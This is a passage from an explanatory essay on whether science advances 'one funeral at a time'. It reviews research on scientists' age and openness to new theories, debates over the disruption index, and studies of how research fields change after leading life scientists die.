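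Sulloway's dataset is far larger than anyone else's, and it shouldn't be dismissed because smaller studies found less. But the effect of age varied widely around the average. In the reception of Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50 among 218 people, so age explained 25% of the variation. In a nineteenth-century dispute over spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from non-living matter, the correlation was +0.09 among 43 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sulloway argues that the effect depends on the kind of theory. Opposing spontaneous generation was the conservative side, and socially liberal scientists were generally more likely to be early adopters. A theory that offends religion or sexual morality may divide older and younger scientists for reasons that have little to do with how long they have been scientists.

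Frederic Townsend tried to reconstruct the research behind Frank Sulloway's *Born to Rebel* and in 2000 published a long critique disputing its results. Most of the dispute was over birth order, but the findings on age depend on the same kind of work. Researchers must decide which controversies to include and which side each long-dead participant was on, and unconscious bias in these decisions could strengthen any pattern they expect. Hull's group and McCann had to make such decisions too, though each studied only one theory.

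### Conversion, arrival and departure

None of these comparisons of old and young shows how much of a change in a field came from younger scientists replacing older ones. Hull's study follows 67 scientists for ten years but leaves out everyone who became a scientist during that time, so it can count conversions but can't compare their effect with that of newcomers.

*Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991), by Gorham, examines a single scientist, James Jeans, an English mathematical physicist who resisted Planck's own quantum theory. Jeans was still defending classical explanations of radiation at the Solvay conference of 1911, but he changed sides within about two years and in 1914 published an influential report in favour of the new theory. Azoulay and colleagues count the paper among the tests that gave Planck's principle little support. Jeans is a counterexample to the claim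 that opponents never change their minds, but he was only in his mid-thirties, so his case is weak evidence about older scientists.

Part of the reason why studies of the principle disagree, according to Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, is that some count only arrivals in a field and others only departures. They borrow a method from evolutionary ecology that separates the two and also measures change within individuals. For a field of constant size, it divides the growth in a theory's support into three parts:

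growth = *i*(*N* − *M*) + *e*(*M* − *L*) + *c*

Here *M* is the theory's share of support at the start, *N* is its share among newcomers and *L* is its share among those who leave. Scientists arrive at rate *i* and leave at rate *e*, and conversions among those who stay add *c* to the total.

In the earlier example, support rises from 20 to 70 in a field of a hundred while thirty people leave, three of them supporters, and thirty supporters join. Newcomers contribute 0.3 × (100% − 20%), or 24 percentage points, and departures contribute 0.3 × (20% − 10%), or 3 points. Departures account for very little of the change because most people in the field opposed the theory at the start, and those who left were not much more hostile to it than those who stayed.

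Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among writers contributed more to the change in topics than individual writers switching topics did, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. This result may not carry over to scientists, because a novelist who never takes up a topic has not rejected any evidence. But the same calculation could be done for scientists with only a list of who was active in each period and what they thought or worked on. Data like Messeri's could be used for this if newcomers were added.

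### Who makes the discoveries

The evidence gives little support to the idea that young scientists are the most likely to make revolutionary discoveries, although Kuhn thought that the inventors of new paradigms were nearly always very young or very new to their field. Hektoen International quotes a finding that middle-aged scientists were more likely than any other age group to make such discoveries. The philosopher of science K. Brad Wray has defended this view. His study of bacteriology between 1877 and 1898, which Nintil describes, found that middle-aged scientists made the key advances and older scientists made the fewest.

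Raw counts of discoveries by age can mislead. If half of a field is under thirty-five but makes only a third of its discoveries, young scientists are producing less than their share, even if there are many famous examples of them. The counts need to be compared with the number of scientists of each age working at the time, which is harder to find out than the birth dates of famous scientists.

The age at which scientists make major discoveries has also changed too much for biology to be the main explanation. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) describes a study of Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, about two-thirds of winners had done their prize-winning work before forty, and about a fifth before thirty. By 2000, such work before thirty had almost disappeared. Jones and Weinberg's *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*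 finds that the age of great achievement varies much more between periods than between fields, and that it changes with the length of training and the share of work that is theoretical. The shift was most pronounced in physics, around the time quantum mechanics emerged.

On this evidence, youth helps most when there is little to learn first, which is closer to Kuhn's point about newness to a field than to his point about age. Dietrich and Srinivasan (2011), according to Nintil, also support the point about newness. They traced Nobel laureates' work back to the original idea and found that such ideas became rare after a scientist's second decade in a field. But the ideas were also concentrated in people's twenties and early thirties, and because most laureates entered their fields young, it is hard to separate the effect of age from that of time in the field. The Nobel Prize also cannot go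 to the dead, so people who do great work late are less likely to live long enough to win it.

### Theories that won

Nearly all of these studies start from a theory that proved right, or at least came to be accepted, and score scientists by how soon they accepted it. This makes caution look like a fault. Suppose younger scientists accept 60% of bold new theories and older ones 40%, whether or not the theories are true, and suppose one such theory in five is true. A historian who studies only the true theories will find that the younger scientists were right 60% of the time and the older ones 40%. Across all the theories, counting the rejection of a false theory as right, the older scientists were right 56% of the time and the younger ones 44%.

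The remedy is to study theories that failed as well, which hardly anyone has done. Diamond (1988) looked at polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s and turned out to be the product of impurities. Nintil reports that young scientists were no more likely than old ones to believe in it. This counts against the idea that the young accept anything new, though it is only one episode. Psychoanalysis shows the strongest effect of age that Sulloway quotes, but research psychologists have since abandoned much of it, so the older people who resisted Freud may have been showing good judgement.

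Geologists who held out against plate tectonics may have had good reasons at the time, even though the theory is now secure. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), a scientist who took part in the change recalls that earth scientists adopted the theory in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it. A few major observations seemed to contradict it, and its supporters set them aside to deal with later. Geologists who waited for those problems to be resolved and geologists who refused to read the papers both appear slow in the data.

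Studying only theories that succeeded also limits what these studies can show about delay. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and did not accept that continents move until forty years later. A geologist who was forty-five in 1925 would have been eighty-six in 1966. Messeri's sample of people active in the 1960s therefore contains few of the scientists who rejected Wegener, and much of the generational replacement Planck described could have happened before the period it covers. Those scientists did not necessarily hold geology back. Wegener had no convincing mechanism, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years of getting strong evidence, which suggests that a lack of evidence had caused the delay. But no study of how fast scientists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s can settle whether the earlier generation slowed the field.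 Any good theory that senior scientists suppressed so thoroughly that nobody revived it would also be missing from these samples.

These samples are also selective, because historians can date the opinions only of scientists who recorded them. Suppose ten of twenty elderly scientists accept a theory in print and the other ten reject it, but five of those opponents have stopped publishing. The record then shows ten accepters out of fifteen, or 67%, when the true share is 50%. If silent opponents were mostly old, the studies understate the effect of age. Diamond met an extreme version of this problem when he tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory, an innovation in economics that he dated to 1871. The people on his list of those who had accepted it were between four and thirty-four years old in 1871. Because he had no older economists to compare with the young, he considered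 the test of questionable value.

Scientific revolutions may also be a poor test of stubbornness. Azoulay and colleagues point out that they are rare, and that once a new paradigm has emerged, ignoring it has serious consequences. A geologist who still denied in 1975 that continents move would have had trouble publishing, whatever his age. In most research, though, a scientist can pass over a new technique or a neighbouring field's results for decades without being plainly wrong. Nintil suggests that older scientists would accept the overthrow of a central doctrine about as fast as anyone else, but would be slower to notice that a method they have never used would get them further.

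## Do scientists produce less new work as their careers lengthen?

Scientific revolutions are rare, but scientists can take up something new in any year of ordinary research, and their publications show whether they did. *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Cui, Lin and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2026, is one of the largest studies of these records. The sample was 12.5 million people who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to a University of Chicago account, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026). The study measured career age from a scientist's first publication.

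The answer depends on what counts as new. As scientists' careers lengthen, their papers become more novel, meaning that they combine areas of research that earlier papers had not connected. But their papers become less disruptive, meaning that later papers that cite them are more likely to cite their sources too. The average age of the work that scientists cite also rises by about a month for each year of their career.

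Two of the co-authors describe these results differently. Lingfei Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing people "are not less creative, they are just creative differently". James Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Evans's claim needs much more evidence than Wu's, and a lot of the evidence for it depends on how the team measured disruption.

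### How the disruption index works

The disruption index is a citation measure of whether later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on. Bornmann (2024), in *In search of innovative potential*, traces it to Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who devised it for patents in 2017. Wu, Evans and a colleague adapted it to scientific papers two years later. It is

D = (*Ni* − *Nj*) / (*Ni* + *Nj* + *Nk*)

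where *Ni* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper being scored, *Nj* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *Nk* is the number that cite only the references. Scores run from −1 to 1. The thought behind it is that if a paper makes its sources obsolete, later authors will cite the paper and stop citing the sources.

| Invented paper | *Ni* | *Nj* | *Nk* | D |
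|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three later papers cite it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three later papers cite it, and many still cite its sources | 2 | 1 | 97 | 0.01 |
| A thousand later papers cite it | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| One later paper cites it, and the database lists no references for it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give the first case in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, their reply to the *Science* paper. A paper with three citations scores higher on the index than one with a thousand, though nobody would call the less-cited paper a breakthrough. Cui and colleagues had written that the index lets them "operationalize Kuhnian paradigm shift".

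Larrègue and Gingras add that averaging over millions of papers won't fix this. That is true only if the errors are biased in one direction, because random errors would mostly cancel out. There is some reason to think they are biased. Baten (2025) analysed 28 million articles published between 1971 and 2020 and found that papers with high disruption scores tend to have fewer citations. He also found that teams with more beginners score as more disruptive. This agrees with Cui and colleagues but isn't independent support, since it relies on the same kind of score. But the beginners' highly disruptive papers were also highly cited, so obscure papers can't account for all of their advantage.

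A more worrying bias is that a paper's disruption score depends on which works it cites. Suppose thirty later papers cite a paper and none of them, nor any other paper, cites its sources, so that it scores 1. If the paper had also cited one classic work, and fifteen of those thirty papers cited that classic too, it would score 0, although its findings would be the same. If senior scientists cite more classics, that alone will lower their scores, and the fall in disruption will partly be the ageing of their references counted a second time.

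The effect of career age is also hard to separate from that of calendar time. One of the main results, according to Larrègue and Gingras, is that 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years became much less likely to write a paper in the most disruptive 10% as their careers went on. The data end in 2020, so these scientists had all started by about 1980, and their early papers are decades older than their late ones. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defend their earlier finding that disruption scores have been falling across science as a whole. Unless each paper is ranked against others from the same year, this general decline will account for some of the apparent effect of career age.

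Critics dispute that the general decline is real. INSEAD, the business school where Michael Park works, describes an exchange in *Nature* in August 2026 in which critics argued that the decline partly reflects database entries with no listed references, like the last paper in the table. Park and his co-authors reran the analysis with the critics' dataset and exclusions, and report that a large decline remained. Both explanations complicate comparisons of early and late papers, because a real decline would lower everyone's later scores and missing references would inflate their earlier ones.

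### Iraq and Nigeria at the top

Cui and colleagues also reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Their chart left many countries unlabelled, so Larrègue and Gingras redrew it from the same data with the names added. Iraq came first, with positive scores for 57.5% of its articles, and Nigeria had 56%. India was 26th with 34.3%, and China was 66th with 26.9%.

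Differences in career age can't explain this. The average career age was 5.2 years in Iraq, 5.5 in Nigeria and 5.4 in China, yet Iraq's share of disruptive articles was twice China's. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones. The evidence for size is weak, since the correlation between a country's number of authors and its share of disruptive articles was −0.20, accounting for only 4% of the variation. Local referencing seems a more likely explanation, because a paper scores well when later authors cite it instead of the foreign work it used.

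This nearly invalidates the ranking of countries and any lesson about national competitiveness, but it is less damaging to the finding about careers. Most scientists spend their working lives in one or two countries, so comparing a scientist's late papers with her early ones should largely remove the effect of habits that differ between Iraq and China. But the comparison still needs scores that track something scientists would recognise as new. Larrègue and Gingras cite Leibel and colleagues (2026), who found that disruption scores did not correlate with researchers' assessments of their own papers.

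Cui and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early October 2026. *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index* defends the index against earlier doubts about its robustness, but it defends the finding that large teams are less disruptive, which does not concern age.

### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at seventy. Several accounts credit the change to the Supreme Court, but Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, attribute it to amendments to the law on age discrimination, which took effect that January. Cui and colleagues used the end of mandatory retirement to test whether longer careers lead a country's scientists to cite older work. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the age of references in American papers with the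 change over the same period in British papers, a similar group that the law did not affect. They concluded that ending mandatory retirement caused a sustained shift towards older literature in the United States.

Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant in only two years, 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In a second database, Web of Science, they found that the average reference between 1995 and 2024 was 9.9 years old in British papers and 10 years old in American ones. In Cui and colleagues' own data, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, five years before the law changed. Larrègue and Gingras also note that the two national series have a correlation of 0.97, but this proves little, because two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if the gap between them widens.

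Even a shift of 0.3 years is too large to be a believable effect of the law. If references age by a month for each year of career, that shift would mean that the average American author's career grew 3.6 years longer, relative to the average British author's, within about five years. But Fons-Rosen and colleagues report that only about half of the professors employed at sixty-five were still employed at sixty-nine, both before and after the change. Some universities had never had a compulsory retirement age, and others made exceptions. The law therefore affected only a small group at the end of their careers. Cui and colleagues find that ideas age more than proportionately as the average age of a field rises, but that effect would have to be enormous to explain a 0.3-year shift.

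The absence of a clear effect is poor evidence that ageing faculties do no harm, because the law ending compulsory retirement didn't change their age by much. The average age of American chemistry professors rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Fons-Rosen and colleagues estimate that changes in the number of people hired account for half of this rise, and that hiring and later retirement together account for nearly 80%. If older faculties do slow a field down, hiring more young people would probably help more than bringing back compulsory retirement.

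### Older references without the index

Anyone who rejects the disruption index can't rely on the decline in disruption or the ranking of countries. The finding that scientists cite older work as their careers lengthen doesn't depend on the index, because it needs only publication dates. The rise in novel combinations doesn't either, because the team measured it separately, but Baten's results make it less certain. He found more unusual combinations in teams with more beginners. Both results could be right, since one concerns individuals and the other teams, but they don't support a simple account in which young scientists overturn ideas and older ones combine them.

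In an earlier preprint, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) followed 1.1 million people with careers of at least twenty years. Over forty years of work, the average age of their references rose from eight years to twelve. For someone who worked from 1980 to 2020, this would move the average publication date of her references forward thirty-six years, from 1972 to 2008. If she had stopped reading new work in 1980, every reference in her last papers would have been at least forty years old. Field mattered more than career stage, since references averaged 12.7 years old in mathematics and 7.1 in computer science.

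The work a scientist cites most over her whole career typically appeared two years before her own first paper, Pittwire reports. This is a more striking sign of attachment, but it is partly arithmetic, because a work that appears halfway through a career can be cited only in the second half, while one that was there at the start can be cited throughout. Cui, Wu and Evans also found that references aged faster for scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years than for those whose biggest success came late. That fits the idea that scientists stay with the approach that made their reputation, though people who succeed early may simply have found a problem worth decades of work.

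*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008), an older study of 6,388 Quebec professors who published between 2000 and 2007, found a different pattern. The literature they cited became more recent with age from 28 to 40, then steadily older from 41 onwards. Gingras and his colleagues concluded that older professors were further from the forefront of research, but they compared people of different ages in the same period, so they could not separate age from cohort. Yves Gingras now objects to reading so much into citations.

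Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior of researchers?*, tested that conclusion on 21,562 lead authors in astronomy, mathematics, robotics, ecology and economics. Senior authors cited older work on average in every field but robotics. Almost all of the difference came from works more than ten years old. Among the remaining references, the share less than five years old was roughly the same at every career age. Senior authors were also no more likely than junior ones to reuse references from paper to paper.

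An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a junior and a senior author each list forty references.

| Age of the work cited | Junior author | Senior author |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 20 | 16 |
| Five to ten years | 10 | 8 |
| Over ten years | 10 | 16 |
| Share of all references under five years | 50% | 40% |
| Share under five years, ignoring works over ten | 67% | 67% |

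Milojević's conclusion that senior researchers do not fall behind in citing the most recent literature is a little too generous. They did not use more references per page than their juniors, so the extra old works they cite must replace newer ones. The senior author in the example cites four fewer recent papers, though we can't tell from these counts whether she ignored them or had a better use for the space.

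### Who uses new ideas first

Novelty can be measured from the words scientists use, without relying on citations. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles. According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), they identified common words and phrases of up to three words, found when each first appeared, and checked which authors used them while they were still new. Scientists were much more likely to use new ideas in the first ten to fifteen years of their careers than later.

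This is better evidence than the disruption index for the claim that older scientists take up new topics and methods less often. A new gene or technique needs a name, and an author who works on it can hardly avoid using that name. But a new phrase can be a new label for an old idea. And because the method starts with phrases that became common, it would have missed most of the new ideas that came to nothing. The result could therefore mean that younger scientists are better at spotting good ideas, or that they try more ideas of every kind.

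The papers most likely to use new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In laboratory sciences, the first author has usually done most of the daily work, while the last author runs and funds the laboratory. The senior scientist's involvement is hard to reconcile with Evans's picture of senior scientists as people who fight new ideas. It fits the earlier point that the head of a laboratory can take up a method by hiring someone who knows it. The senior scientist may have chosen the new idea or only allowed it, and the author list doesn't show which.

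Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, studied how new ideas spread from the people who introduce them. They too found young scientists more open to adopting new ideas. But ideas spread furthest when introduced by mid-career scientists, because they are more central in scientific networks. A field made up entirely of newcomers would have many people willing to adopt new ideas but few well placed to spread them.

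Ageing appears to have a milder effect on scientists' total output. Among the Quebec professors who kept publishing, output levelled off at around three papers a year after fifty, but the number of their papers among the most cited 10% in their specialty kept rising until seventy. Selection could explain some of this, because if less successful professors stop publishing in their fifties, the average for those who remain will rise even if nobody improves. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* describes a study that avoided this problem by comparing citations to the same biomedical scientists' early and late work. It found that they peaked early. Older scientists can therefore produce much of a field's influential work even if each of them produces less of it than before.

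### Citing old work and resisting new work

If the biologist who spent twenty-five years growing protein crystals switches completely to the electron microscope, her next paper may still cite crystal studies from the 1990s, because she has to compare her new structure with the old ones and knows that literature well. A student who grows crystals and has never used the microscope may cite only crystal papers from the past three years. Judged by the age of their references, the student looks more open to new work, although only the biologist has changed her method.

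Milojević's results also suggest that citing older literature doesn't necessarily mean resisting new ideas. In every field but robotics, authors who had just entered cited somewhat older literature than colleagues who had been there longer, perhaps because many of the newcomers' papers came from dissertations, which have to review a field's foundations.

Evidence that scientists resist new work has to come from what they write about it. Cui, Wu and Evans used software to classify 236 million citations, and found that critical ones went disproportionately to papers by scientists younger than the critic. The share of a scientist's papers containing at least one critical citation also rose by about 15% over thirty years. However, they counted any citation that compared or contrasted two pieces of work as critical, which could include a sentence noting that two laboratories got different values.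 In the later study, Cui and colleagues counted a citation as critical only if its author challenged, questioned or disagreed with the cited work. They had people label 20,000 examples by hand, and 89% of the 100 labels checked were accurate.

This is the most direct evidence for Evans's view, and it does not depend on the disruption index, but it can't show whether the criticism was fair. An experienced scientist may criticise more because she has seen similar claims fail, and most new claims in her field will come from younger people. The team also compared preprints with their published versions and found, according to Pittwire, that older reviewers steer authors towards older references. Such reviewers are sometimes protecting a favourite theory and sometimes pointing out an earlier result that the author overlooked.

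Cui, Wu and Evans use Einstein as their example of a disruptor who became a gatekeeper, as Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) reports. He spent his later years arguing against quantum mechanics. But they note that he did so partly by devising paradoxes, and that scientists later observed some of the effects he had thought absurd, which helped to entrench the theory. He published the best known of these arguments in 1935, when he was fifty-six.

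## What happens to a field after its leading scientist dies?

Publication records omit the projects scientists decided against, so they cannot directly show whether outsiders avoid a field because of the star who leads it. The best evidence comes from stars who died while still doing research, since the timing of a death is usually unrelated to how the research was going.

The economists Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin began studying the deaths of leading scientists around 2004. Undark reports that they expected a star's collaborators to compete for her position or choose one of their own to lead. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 161 life scientists who died while active. Their quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 10% on average and stayed lower.

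That work left out everyone who had never published with the star. In their 2019 paper on Planck's principle, Azoulay and colleagues included these people and found that after a star dies, her collaborators publish less in her area while non-collaborators publish more. Most of that increase comes from outsiders to the area.

### From 452 deaths to 3,076 subfields

The team began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified through large grants, many citations, many patents, membership of a national academy, or awards for promising researchers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and they had published an average of 138 papers.

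Working out which field each star belonged to was harder. The team used an algorithm from PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers, that compares papers by the words in their titles and abstracts and by the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. They did not define fields by citations or collaborations because a star's death might change both. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, and so probably the head of the laboratory. The papers that the algorithm matched to each one made up a subfield.

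Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003, was last author on twelve papers in his final five years, each of which defined a subfield. For one of these papers, on how budding yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

Azoulay and colleagues use "field" to mean something closer to a single line of research than to genetics or cardiology. By the year of the star's death, the average subfield contained about 76 papers by other people, and the star's collaborators had written roughly 11% of them.

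For comparison, they looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a living star. The two stars had to be no more than five years apart in age, and their papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a paper on the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields, belonging to 5,809 living stars.

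### Why a rise can be a slower decline

The team used difference-in-differences, the method that Cui and colleagues applied to mandatory retirement. Suppose non-collaborators publish ten papers a year in each of two subfields. After one subfield's star dies, they publish 7.6 a year there and 7 a year in the other. Output fell by 30% in the subfield where no star died, so we would have expected 7 papers a year in the first subfield too if its star had lived. It has 7.6 / 7 = 1.086 times that many, so the estimated effect of the death is a rise of 8.6%, even though output there fell by 24%.

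The real data have the same shape. Activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death, partly because of the method, since papers on similar subjects tend to appear close together in time. Activity then declined in both groups, but more slowly where the star had died. A "rise" after a star's death therefore means more papers than in comparable subfields, and the subfield itself may still be shrinking.

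To estimate the effect across all the subfields, the team used a model of the form

expected papers = exp(*b*₁ × After + *b*₂ × After × Lost + controls)

*After* is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. For comparison subfields, the death is that of their counterpart's star. *Lost* is 1 only for subfields that lost their star. The controls account for the calendar year, the subfield's age and any constant characteristics of each subfield. The coefficient *b*₁ captures changes common to both groups around the date of the death, so *b*₂ measures the effect of the death itself. A *b*₂ of 0.082 corresponds to a rise of about 8.6%.

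This estimate is causal only if the two groups would have changed by the same proportion without the deaths. Nobody can observe that, but the groups showed no clear sign of diverging in the years before the deaths. The team also considered whether the stress of being challenged might have killed some stars. About 14% had died of heart attacks, and leaving them out made the rise slightly larger.

### More papers, and better-cited ones

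After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfields, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more. Together they published about 5% more, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1% fall to an 11% rise. The estimated total rose because collaborators wrote only 11% of the papers, so their decline lowered it by 2.3 percentage points while the non-collaborators' increase raised it by 7.7. Both effects grew over the years after the death. Research grants changed in a similar way.

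After a leading scientist dies, the decline in collaborators' output seems to offset less than half of the increase in non-collaborators' output. In a version of Azoulay and colleagues' analysis that counts papers instead of estimating percentages, non-collaborators gained about 0.41 papers per subfield each year and collaborators lost about 0.15. Azoulay and colleagues nonetheless write that the decline largely offsets the increase.

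Most of the extra papers were well cited. The table combines the estimated changes with the mix of papers that non-collaborators had written before the death, so its last column is approximate.

| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Share of earlier papers | Change after the death | Extra papers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 10% | −3% | −0.3 |
| Second quarter | 20% | +1% | 0.2 |
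| Third quarter | 30% | +3% | 0.9 |
| Top 25%, below the top 5% | 31% | +13% | 4.2 |
| Top 5%, below the top 1% | 8% | +26% | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 2% | +38% | 0.7 |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. About seven of the roughly eight extra papers rank in the top quarter. The 38% rise, from a coefficient of 0.320, is the most striking result, but the absolute change is small because the average subfield had only just over one such paper by the time its star died. The newcomers' success is also surprising, because scientists usually face a pivot penalty, meaning that their work has less impact the further it moves from what they did before.

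### Sudden deaths and the size of the effect

A star scientist who knows she is dying can hand over projects and promote a successor. Sudden deaths rule this out, so they are the best evidence of how losing a star affects a field. In their online appendix, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin separate the 185 stars who died suddenly from the 229 who died after a long illness.

Non-collaborators' output rose by 2.6% after sudden deaths, with a plausible range from a 7% fall to a 13% rise, and by 13.7% after long illnesses. The difference could be due to chance, but the sudden deaths, which are the cleanest part of the sample, do not show that non-collaborators publish more overall. They did publish more highly cited work, with papers in the top 1% by citations rising by 36% after sudden deaths and by 40% after long illnesses. The shift towards highly cited papers is therefore better supported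 than the 8.6% rise in overall output.

The size of the rise also depends on how the team analysed the data. When they combined all of each star's subfields into one, non-collaborators' output rose by 28%. They describe this as very similar to the main result, though it is more than three times as large. When they used one comparison subfield for each affected one instead of about ten, the rise was 5%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

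The estimate for collaborators has varied too. PBS, citing an earlier draft, reported a fall of about 40%, twice the published figure. The combined analysis gives a fall of 11%, though the true effect could be zero. The direction of each effect is the same in all these versions, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Who the newcomers are

After a star died, established scientists from outside her subfields published more there, while rivals who already knew the subject apparently did not. The team calculated what share of each author's earlier papers fell within the star's subfields. Papers in those subfields by established authors who had never published there rose by 12%. Papers by authors who had published more than 37% of their earlier work there fell by 7%, though that estimate is very imprecise.

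Most of these outsiders had published before. People publishing their first paper wrote only about 1% of the papers in these subfields, so they could not account for much of the growth. In Kuhn's terms, the outsiders were new to the field without necessarily being young, though Azoulay and colleagues did not study inventors of paradigms.

Some of the newcomers later became leading scientists themselves, joining a national academy or winning a post from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biologists. Papers with at least one of these future leaders among their authors rose by 23%, compared with 7% for papers with none.

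The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions. Papers closest in subject to the star's own rose by 12%, while more distant ones didn't rise. But the newcomers drew on different literature. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while those that cited something from it didn't rise. Their references also tended to be more recent. For example, a specialist in imaging might take up the question of how yeast forms spores and cite other imaging papers instead of the yeast literature. She could still know the wider subject well, since an average subfield has about 76 papers and an author can easily cite none of them.

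Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers overturned the star's beliefs. They scored the newcomers' papers with a version of the disruption index that leaves out *Nk*, the number of later papers that cite a work's references but not the work itself. The growth came from papers with middling scores, and the number of papers in the most disruptive 5% did not grow. The index is too unreliable for this to be strong evidence, but the result fits the team's description of many small revolutions, in which new ideas become prominent without displacing the old ones.

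### Why outsiders might stay away

Few stars held formal power to keep rivals out by turning down their grant applications or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a panel that judged applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited a journal. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results. Stars may still have rejected rivals' work as anonymous reviewers, which the study could not observe.

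Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that a star's eminence deters outsiders. Suppose a biologist can do work worth 10 in her own field, or take an idea into a star's field, where it would be worth 30 if people accepted it and nothing if they didn't. If she thinks her chance of acceptance is 30% while the star is alive, entering is worth 9 on average, and she stays where she is. If the star's death raises her estimate to 40%, entering is worth 12, and she moves. Because she acts on her own estimate, a fairly small change in it alters her decision, whether or not the star would really have opposed her.

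If this is right, the deaths of more eminent stars should draw in more outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations and by 4% after the death of one below the median. When stars were divided by funding instead, the rises were 18% and 1%. But for academy members and Howard Hughes investigators, the most honoured stars, the rise was only 3% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the theory poorly, because outsiders should find these stars the most intimidating.

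The team treats these comparisons as correlations. Although the timing of a death is close to random, a scientist's eminence is not, and well-funded stars may work in subfields that would attract newcomers for other reasons.

A star's death might also attract newcomers because it leaves problems unsolved and grant money unclaimed. The counts exclude the star's own papers, so if an outsider solves a problem that the star would have solved, non-collaborators' output rises even if the star had deterred nobody. A well-funded star would leave more behind, so this explanation also predicts the difference by funding. But it doesn't explain as well why the newcomers were outsiders. Scientists already working in the subfield were best placed to take over the star's problems, yet they did not publish noticeably more. Deterrence explains this better, because the star had not deterred the scientists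 who were already there.

### Barriers that outlast the star

Surviving collaborators might also keep outsiders out of a subfield. One of them might sit on the panel that reviews an outsider's grant application, or the group might agree so closely on how to do the research that a newcomer sees no way in. To test this, the team split the subfields of the more highly cited stars at the median of each of six measures. The table shows the rise in non-collaborators' papers above and below each median.

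| Measure of closure | Rise where it was low | Rise where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Papers are close together in subject | 22% | 7% |
| Papers cite others in the same subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Authors write with one another's co-authors | 14% | 7% |
| Star's collaborators write editorials, a sign of journal influence | 16% | 9% |
| Star's collaborators sit on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Star's collaborators hold the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

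All six differences are in the direction expected from closure. But Azoulay and colleagues report that the differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant, and the −8% estimate comes from a small group of subfields and its true value could easily be positive. These results are also correlations, for the same reason as the results on eminence.

The pattern mostly disappears among less-cited stars and reverses on two of the six measures. After these stars died, non-collaborators' papers rose by 16% in fields where the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels but did not rise in other fields. The team concentrated on the more eminent stars because few outsiders entered after the others died. That would explain the lack of a difference among less-cited stars, but not a reversal. The evidence for closure is therefore weaker than the evidence that outsiders enter at all.

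Collaborators may also influence a field by promoting the star's work after her death. *Death of the Salesman, but Not the Sales Force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018), a study of the deaths of 720 elite life scientists, starts from the idea that death stops a scientist promoting her own work but prompts others to promote it more. A loyal group could keep attention on the star's approach this way without rejecting anyone's paper.

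### Were the stars behind the times?

These results do not show that the stars opposed new ideas, because the team did not measure the stars' opinions of them. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 11% when the star died before 61 and by only 1% when the star was 61 or older. If stubborn old scientists were the problem, the rise should have been largest after the oldest stars died. The two estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects might be equal, but they do not support the idea that stars do more to keep people out as they get older.

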